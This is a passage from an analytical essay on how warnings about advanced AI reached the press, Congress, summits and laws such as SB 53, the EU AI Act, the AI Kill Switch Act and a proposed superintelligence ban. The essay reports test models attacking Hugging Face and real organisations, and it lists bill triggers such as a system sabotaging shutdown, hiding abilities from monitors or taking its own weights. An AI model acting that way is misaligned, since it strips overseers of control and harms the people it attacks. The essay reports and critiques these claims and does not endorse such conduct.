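Karpf avoids both mistakes. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but asks why that should entitle Amodei, or the industry, to decide how fast AI develops. For Anthropic itself, one answer is in the share filing, which shows that the founders collectively control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the public buys.

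## How the claims reach the press and lawmakers

Chief executives' essays are one of several ways that forecasts reach policymakers. Since 2023, researchers and company staff have also signed open letters, resigned in public and testified to legislators, while donors have paid for people to work on AI in and around government. The claims often change along the way. A headline writer can present a guarded sentence from a letter as a demand, and a senator can repeat the hope that AI will one day cure cancer but leave out "one day".

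### Four open letters

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the first of four prominent letters in March 2023. The signatories asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers would not. None of the leading developers stopped. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The Future of Life Institute published the third letter, a call to prohibit superintelligence, in October 2025. The signatories of the fourth, *Pacing the Frontier*, all worked for AI companies. It appeared in July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

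| Letter | Some of the signatories | Danger named | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | Developers should pause the largest training runs for six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Extinction | No specific measure |
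| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry | A range from economic obsolescence to extinction | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,171 company employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist | AI progress that outruns understanding and control | The US government should support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI |

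The heads of the leading companies signed the statement that contained no specific demands, but they did not sign the pause letter or the 2025 call for a prohibition. Musk is a partial exception, since he signed the pause letter in the same month that he set up an AI company of his own. The 2025 call drew unusually broad political support. Its signatories included Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, who agrees with few of the others about anything else. This breadth is useful evidence about the politics of AI, but it provides almost no evidence about the technology itself.

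The July letter is the most careful of the four. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress, and that there is a "real risk" of losing control. The first claim reports what the companies believe, and the signatories present the last as conjecture. They asked for "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", which leaves open whether anyone should use those tools. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Amodei signed the letter and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI also expressed support.

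Gold (2026), in CNN's report *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety could catch up. This missed a distinction, because the letter's wording let people sign if they wanted a way to slow development but did not want to slow it now. thezvi, who supports the letter, makes this point in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He admires the organisers for avoiding the word "pause" and for leaving the full scale of the threat unstated, because this brought in people who doubted the stronger claims.

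He then concludes too much from the result, saying the letter shows that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next. But if the organisers chose words that people with milder worries could accept, we can't infer from the signatures how many signatories are terrified. We also can't infer from the total of 1,171 what share of the industry agrees, because the signatories came from nearly a dozen firms, some of them enormous, and nobody knows how many employees saw the letter and declined to sign.

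### A resignation and its audience

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. He had spent nearly all of that time at OpenAI and had moved to Anthropic only that summer. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives".

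International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that the thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises the Wall Street Journal interview that had broken the story. Coxon told the newspaper that he had joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and had found its efforts sincere. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that exceeds human ability without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

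Coxon was better placed to make some of the thread's claims than others. He said he had watched AI improve at first hand and that progress was not slowing, which is an observation. He also said that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", which is testimony about his colleagues. In the translation printed by Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he added that this was not a marketing trick, because executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and voice them in private. If he is right, the public warnings understate insiders' fears, whereas the marketing explanation implies that they exaggerate them. But he named no one, so outsiders can't check his account. His prediction to the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 is conjecture, and training models gave him no special way to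 test it.

Two colleagues supported Coxon's account of what AI developers believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, but stressed that current models pose relatively little risk. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that concern tends to increase with seniority. Agreement among three people from one company makes Coxon's account of its culture more credible, but doesn't establish what most AI developers think. Hubinger's ten-year period is also much longer than the "end of the decade", which was little more than three years away.

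The claim then spread from X to television. On the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", and the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, told ABC's The View that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". He recalled Musk once telling him that the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10% to 20%. Cruz was supporting one insider's judgement with another's, and neither insider had shown how he reached it.

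In Congress, members used the resignation to support measures they already favoured. Representative Ted Lieu called it "exhibit number 739" for his AI Kill Switch Bill, while Senator Bernie Sanders cited a poll in favour of banning superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's post, which by then had more than 100 million views, with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one piece of legislation. This may overstate the post's influence, since Cruz and Sanders had both already been working on AI bills and the July break-ins had alarmed legislators before it appeared. The New York City Council invited Coxon to testify in person because its Speaker, Julie Menin, wanted whistleblowers at a hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at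 New York City hearing* (2026).

An essay in Prospect complains that there was "remarkably—I would say dismayingly—little interrogation" in this coverage of where the claims came from, and that reporters assumed the people who make the technology must know best. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in the essay, objects that news coverage presented industry insiders as authorities and put critics in a "sceptics box".

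The complaint is fair about the interviews it describes. A reporter could have asked Coxon how many colleagues had told him they feared extinction, what he had seen at Anthropic in so short a time, and why his dates were so much earlier than most forecasters'. But the essay doesn't include such questions either. It argues that the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" and not the numbers or probabilities, then traces the fear of artificial beings back to *Frankenstein* and the 1920 play *R.U.R.* The age of a story has no bearing on whether this version is true. Calling Coxon a "junior researcher" also does little to weaken his claims, since Hinton, who is far more senior, holds a similar view.

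The essay is more persuasive on why this resignation had such an impact. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the same danger, and safety researchers had since left OpenAI with similar warnings. Earlier in 2026, a safety researcher left Anthropic, warning that the world was in peril. Coxon added little evidence to their warnings, but he spoke after a summer of hacking incidents and within days of OpenAI's claim that it had built AGI, when far more people were ready to listen.

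In November, Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted that superintelligence "is arriving" and that humanity might lose control of it. Representative Yassamin Ansari and Sanders responded within a day with calls for a pause and a ban, Common Dreams reports. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang had not offered to slow Meta's work or asked governments to intervene, and wanted public debate to stop "taking its cues from the AI industry". The legislators who quoted Wang did take their topic from the industry, but the policies they called for went much further than his post.

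### What the newspapers printed

Studies of past years suggest that stories of doom did not dominate news coverage of AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI and to sort those effects into categories.

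Of the 16,312 articles, 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as lost jobs and election manipulation, and 32.9% mentioned legal matters and rights, including privacy and discrimination. Cognitive risks, such as overreliance on chatbots, appeared in 14.2% and unsafe content in 8.3%. Existential risks ranked fifth of the six categories, appearing in 7.2%, or about 1,180 articles, which is less than 3% of all the AI articles collected. Environmental risks came last at 1.9%.

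The fifth place depends partly on how Allaham and colleagues drew the categories, because a broad heading like "societal" will cover more articles than a narrow one. But privacy and discrimination, which are narrower categories, each appeared in about 13% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. GPT-4o's sorting is a bigger weakness. It scored only 0.60 against human coders across all the categories, on a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, so the researchers kept the six in which it identified at least 70% of the relevant cases. They also could not access roughly three quarters of the articles they had located, because of paywalls and dead links, and their count gives a passing mention the same weight as a front-page story.

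Outlets on the political right mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than those on the left (9.1% against 6.8%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, examines politics further, using 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It draws on the same news database and the same months as the first study, so it doesn't independently confirm it. Priorities varied by country, with socioeconomic and environmental harms appearing in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones.

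In the American part of the sample, the same label covered different concerns in left-wing and right-wing outlets, so a politician who hears that both sides worry about AI safety may be hearing about two different problems. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% of those from left-wing ones. But the right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots skewed against conservatives and a Google image generator that portrayed the founding fathers as people of colour, while the left-wing ones wrote about mortgage algorithms that rejected black applicants and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. In the category for failures of AI systems, left-wing outlets described chatbots with flimsy safeguards, while right-wing outlets were more likely to describe the annihilation of humankind.

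In a closer study of fewer newspapers, João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen examined AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their finding as "open-ended technological inevitability", meaning that journalists presented AI's arrival as unavoidable and its course as uncertain. All three papers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães concludes that journalists did not simply hype AI but still served the big technology companies by treating it as inevitable. He argues that they could have given more space to people who wanted to resist it.

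In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) compared the views of Dutch news media and their audience on ChatGPT and found no clear moral panic. Researchers at Bar-Ilan University judged worldwide coverage of ChatGPT's first year more harshly. They call the political reporting "apocalyptic", but they use the word broadly. Their examples include fears of manipulated elections and an NPR warning that the chatbot confidently makes things up, neither of which concerns human extinction.

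These studies count against the belief that doom dominated the news up to October 2024. They don't show whether a few stories about existential risk had a large influence, since a minister may remember one warning from Hinton better than fifty articles about chatbots in schools. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people talk about AI, notes that large-scale research in this area "remains relatively small". The news studies all predate the summer and autumn of 2026, so until someone repeats the counts for September 2026, the claim that extinction now dominates the news is an impression, though a reasonable one for that month.

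### What senators heard

Between 2023 and 2024, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, grouped statements from all 15 hours of testimony by theme to identify the assumptions that industry witnesses and senators shared. Three stood out: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

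The first assumption produced the largest number in the hearings. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the pause letter, valued success in building AGI at "at least $14 quadrillion". Leach calculates that this is more than 200 times the value of the entire US stock market, and Russell didn't tell the senators how he had arrived at it. The figure is as much a conjecture as any estimate of extinction, though Russell is better known for warnings. Altman was more careful, telling the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

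Belief in inevitability limited what the senators were prepared to consider. Blumenthal thought that "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away and knew that experts had asked for a pause, but he said he didn't think one would happen because developers were in a gold rush. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Frightening forecasts did not lead to proposals to slow down in these hearings, which therefore offer little support for the view that talk of catastrophe pushes legislators into drastic measures.

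Leach's argument is weaker where it attributes the shared assumptions to the technology industry. In the text, Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight of them came purely from technology companies, and another five had a partial or former connection, including critics of the industry such as Gary Marcus and Margaret Mitchell. The rest included law professors, publishers, broadcasters and a state election official.

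The order of the quotations also weakens Leach's evidence that senators took up the industry's ideas. Leach pairs a remark by William Dally of Nvidia, that the AI genie is out of the bottle, with the same metaphor from Senator Cory Booker, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons contrasted Chinese and democratic AI four hearings before the chief executive whom Leach quotes to illustrate where that idea came from. The senators could have absorbed these views from industry lobbyists earlier, or from newspapers, or the senators and the industry could both have drawn on assumptions about technology that Americans have held for generations.

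A thematic analysis like this can show that an idea was present and how speakers used it, but not how common it was, because Leach gives examples instead of counts. Leach also started from theories about hidden power and industry influence, which makes contrary statements easier to overlook. The analysis covers only six hearings of one subcommittee, held under Democratic control when most senators were new to the subject.

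By April 2026 the mood in Congress had become more anxious, at least at one House roundtable. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Dave Min, describes members worrying about government data in chatbots, fake pornography, data centres' energy use and military AI that might refuse orders. Several members brought up Anthropic's recent decision to restrict access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and then asked for more federal money for AI safety research. Extinction was one of many worries, most of which concerned AI that already exists.

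### Money and staff

Hearings are public, but staff do much of the work of informing legislators, and outside money helps determine who is available to do it. The largest funder on the side of people worried about catastrophe has been Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published Carlsmith's report and took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2019 it gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Helen Toner, from the center, testified at the last of the six Senate hearings. Open Philanthropy has also financed the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico reported on these fellowships in October 2023, and critics accused the funder of steering Congress towards distant dangers and away from present ones.

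The Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the four letters, has a different benefactor, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2021 he gave it tokens worth about $665 million on paper.

Companies also spend directly on lobbying and elections. In 2024 OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying, nearly seven times as much as the year before, and Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying across all issues. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others put more than $100 million into launching Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that opposes strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both groups were preparing for the November 2026 midterm elections, so these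 sums understate their eventual spending.

The totals don't show which side has bought more influence. Buterin made a one-time gift for an organisation to spend over many years, Meta lobbies on subjects from privacy to tax, and a fellowship pays for a person whose advice nobody outside the office hears. Fellows may have applied because they already believed that AI is dangerous, and senators may have wanted such fellows because they already worried about AI. To find out whether the fellowships change policy, researchers would need to compare offices that received a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but didn't get one.

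Critics of both sides also overstate the division between worried philanthropists and a confident industry. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune finances Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. By 2026, people at the two leading AI companies were funding opposite sides of the same election campaign. Brockman's money went to opponents of strict regulation, and Anthropic's went to supporters of it.

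## How worry about advanced AI entered institutions and law

Between 2023 and 2026 governments held four international summits on AI, founded institutes to test it, and passed the first laws aimed at the most capable models. Some of these measures clearly came from worry about advanced AI, since their texts describe machines escaping human control. Others followed a well-publicised warning, but politicians may have had different reasons for them.

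It would be good evidence that a warning led to a law if the law's text named the feared danger, the law came after the warning, and its sponsors gave the warning as their reason. Anyone making that claim would also have to consider other causes, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, ordinary worry about hackers, and governments' wish to have AI companies of their own.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

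In June 2023, Rishi Sunak's government announced the first summit, eight days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. That September, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* that talk of superintelligence had begun to shape policy. He noted that Sunak had referred to "superintelligent" AI after meeting the heads of AI companies, and that the British government had chosen "safety" as the summit's theme over subjects such as privacy or AI's effects on workers.

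In the declaration from the Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". National ambition also played a part in the summit, since Sunak wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. Britain might have held a summit on AI after ChatGPT in any case, but without the earlier warnings about advanced AI, it is hard to explain why loss of control was on the agenda.

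| Summit | Title | What the hosts emphasised | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Misuse and loss of control of frontier models | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Safety commitments by 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, work, innovation | Statement that the US and Britain refused to sign |
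| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Sharing AI's benefits | Voluntary declaration by about 90 countries and organisations |

The Korean hosts dropped "safety" from the summit's title, but the companies made their most demanding promise in Seoul. Each agreed to define the levels at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies would set these levels themselves, and nobody could enforce the promise.

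At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. A year later, New Delhi hosted the first of these summits in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a "decisive shift" in New Delhi from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. According to NewsX, India's government said that infrastructure investment promised around the event came to more than $250 billion.

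The New Delhi declaration has many more supporters than the Bletchley Park declaration. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 endorsements at the summit's close, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. But the text consists of voluntary principles under seven headings, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, so countries gave up little by endorsing it.

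Each host chose a theme that suited it, so the summit titles don't show that governments had stopped worrying about advanced AI. India had good reason to care more about access to AI than about a machine that might exist one day. During the same three years, legislators elsewhere were writing provisions about such a machine into law.

### Two institutes change their names

Britain launched the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, building it from a taskforce founded a few months earlier. The United States announced its own institute the same week, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both were to test frontier models, including unreleased ones.

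Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change removed bias, a present harm, from the institute's remit but kept powerful models in it. In July 2026, the institute's test agents attacked real people and organisations.

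Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the American institute's name in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, CAISSI still evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, and the administration reportedly planned in October to move three of its senior officials closer to the president's staff. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that developers share their models before release under a voluntary process that President Trump created in June 2026.

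The executive branch now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, so CAISSI's latest name isn't evidence of what its staff expect AI to become. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, describes ordinary research, testing and standards work. Many mentions of superintelligence in US government documents therefore have nothing to do with machines that surpass people. A description of a particular danger, such as a model that evades control, is much better evidence of where a policy came from than the word itself.

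### Computing power as a legal test

Legislators worried about future AI models have to define them in law before anyone knows what the models can do. They usually do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Computation is measured in individual operations, such as an addition or a multiplication. For a language model, engineers estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it processes in training, then multiplying the result by six.

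Meta trained Llama 3.1, for example, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the threshold of 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act but well below the threshold of 10²⁶ in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023.

Under the AI Act, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Biden's order only required companies to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. It set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a fairly small model of this kind might help someone design a pathogen.

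The case for counting operations is that, for years, models improved fairly predictably as developers used more computation. A company can also estimate the number before training starts, whereas it can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test. Because computation is expensive, the threshold also spares small companies and universities. The AI Act describes computation only as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

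The two thresholds reflect the state of the industry in late 2023. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's threshold covered the best model then on sale, while no known model had reached the American one. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, models would go from the EU threshold to the American one in about a year and a half. No experiment had shown that models become dangerous at either threshold. On the four-step scale, the count of operations is an observed fact and its link to ability is a measured trend, but its link to catastrophe is conjecture.

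Training computation has also become a less reliable guide to a model's ability. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active at a time. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train the weaker GPT-4.5. Developers now get better answers by letting a model work on a problem for longer, which uses computation after training.

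A threshold based on training computation also doesn't account for what people do with a finished model. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened in tests where developers had removed filters, which doesn't change the number of operations used in training. The Commission can partly address this because it may designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk. A law without that option would not cover a dangerous model below its threshold.

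In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They advise legislators to make it possible to replace the measure as well as update the number. Some bills set the threshold in money instead of computation. Because computation gets cheaper each year, a fixed sum such as $100 million exempts ever larger models, while a fixed number of operations brings in ever more developers.

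| Measure | Who or what it covers | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Assess and reduce risks; report incidents | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Models above 10²⁶ | Report training plans and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶; most duties fall on firms with over $500 million in revenue | Publish safety plans; report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
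| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same, with a 72-hour limit for reports | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ | Disclose risks; undergo audits; report incidents | House bill, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems with training costs over $100 million and at least $500 million in yearly revenue | Keep the ability to shut systems down; obey federal orders | In House committee |
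| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence; for the pause, models of at least 10²⁵ | Permanent ban; pause until new rules exist | In committee in both chambers |

### The laws that passed

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, covered uses of AI such as hiring and policing. Member states added general-purpose systems during 2022, starting before ChatGPT appeared, so neither ChatGPT nor the open letters of 2023 can have started that discussion. But the category of systemic risk and the 10²⁵ threshold came out of the final negotiations in December 2023, a month after Bletchley.

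One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, takes its phrase about unintended issues of control word for word from the summit's Bletchley declaration. The phrase appears in a list of risks that "international approaches" have identified. The list also includes bias and discrimination, and models that copy themselves or train other models, which is a short description of the fear of recursive self-improvement.

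Oldenburg and Papyshev write that critical AI scholarship informed the Act and that the Act focuses on present harms rather than speculative future risks. This account fits the 2021 draft and the Act's prohibitions, but it leaves out the rules on systemic risk. In the last weeks of negotiation, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly as industrial policy to protect young European companies such as Mistral.

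In the United States, Biden's order defined the models it covered partly by their potential to evade human control through deception. O'Shaughnessy reports that, a few months before signing it, Biden described an Oval Office meeting about whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain and found plenty more to worry about. But the order also dealt with discrimination, privacy, workers and immigration, so worry about future systems explains only part of it.

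California offers the best-documented case of a campaign leading to a law. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, and would have allowed lawsuits against them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. He also asked a group of academics for advice.

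That advice came in a report by Bommasani and colleagues, who supported no particular bill. They wrote that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are, and described AGI as "an uncertain variable" in the benefits and harms of AI. They recommended that companies disclose more about their models, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener revised his next bill, SB 53, to follow these recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

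SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as one way this might happen. The text, the timing and the identity of the earlier bill's sponsors all support the claim that warnings about future AI influenced this law. But the law is much milder than the one the campaigners first wanted, with no shutdown requirement and a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. It also includes a plan for a public computing cluster, which is industrial policy.

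New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Bommasani and colleagues reported in June 2025 that Illinois legislators were also considering a bill on severe risks, which included annual outside audits.

Some state efforts failed. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed requiring public safety plans and incident reports for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The White House told the state senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it in 2027, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

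### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, but superintelligence had appeared in its bills since at least 2025. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bipartisan bill to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the programme would focus especially on systems that might match people in most fields and modify themselves to escape control. The bill has not reached the Senate floor.

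Military planners were more successful. *Senate Bill 2604*, from July 2025, proposed making the Secretary of Defense set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. That December, Congress used the annual defence act to create a similar body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose subjects include the path to AGI. The committee may reflect hopes of military advantage as much as fear of AGI.

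#### The shutdown bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident".

The bill's contents make it less plausible that the attack on Hugging Face prompted it, although the dates fit. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that an incident would count only if it happened outside structured testing, and that the bill covers systems companies offer to others. The attack began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it. Two days is also very little time to draft such a detailed bill, and SB 1047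 had proposed a mandatory shutdown capability two years earlier.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that could lead to a federal order, including a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from monitors, gaining access to its own weights without permission, or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. People who fear a catastrophe had been describing these failures for years. Most likely, the attack gave the sponsors a good moment to act on an older fear. Lieu's own explanation was that AI had moved from answering questions to taking actions.

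Under Lieu and Moran's proposal, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to limit access to a system, reduce its computing power or turn it off, in proportion to the danger. The company would carry out the order itself. Frazier (2026) complains in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it unclear who would use them, on what, and when. Lieu and Moran specify who, but their triggers are still loosely defined. Read literally, they would cover a chatbot that flatters its users, because it is pursuing a goal its developer never intended.

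Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a different problem in the Reason article. He thinks companies would do only what the rules require, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. That could happen, but the past year gives no reason to think that competition alone was producing enough safety.

Lieu wanted the bill passed before the outgoing Congress ended on 3 January 2027. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If it fails, he can introduce it again from a stronger position, since House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus.

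#### The ban on superintelligence

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He introduced the bill on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. Both went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would also stop the training of models using more than 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. The department's head would revise the threshold every year.

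The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. An early summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition would also have banned AGI, and a prosecutor could have argued that it covered models already on sale. The definition in the introduced bill required a system to exceed human performance across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A system able to destroy or disempower humanity would also count.

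The new wording is closer to what researchers mean by superintelligence, but nobody knows how to test in advance whether a machine could disempower humanity. The lack of a test matters more in a bill than in an academic paper, because the penalties reach 20 years in prison, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports. The pause would be easier to enforce, since a court can count operations.

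The sponsors gave two main reasons for a ban in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The first was the summer's break-ins, which they described as AI "escaping human control", though Anthropic had blamed its own cases mainly on badly configured tests. The second was that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to stop if their models became too dangerous. Meta had published its promise to meet a commitment it made at the Seoul summit, so a voluntary pledge became an argument for a ban. The sponsors added that no company had taken "meaningful steps" to honour these promises, which overlooks OpenAI's two-week pause in training in August.

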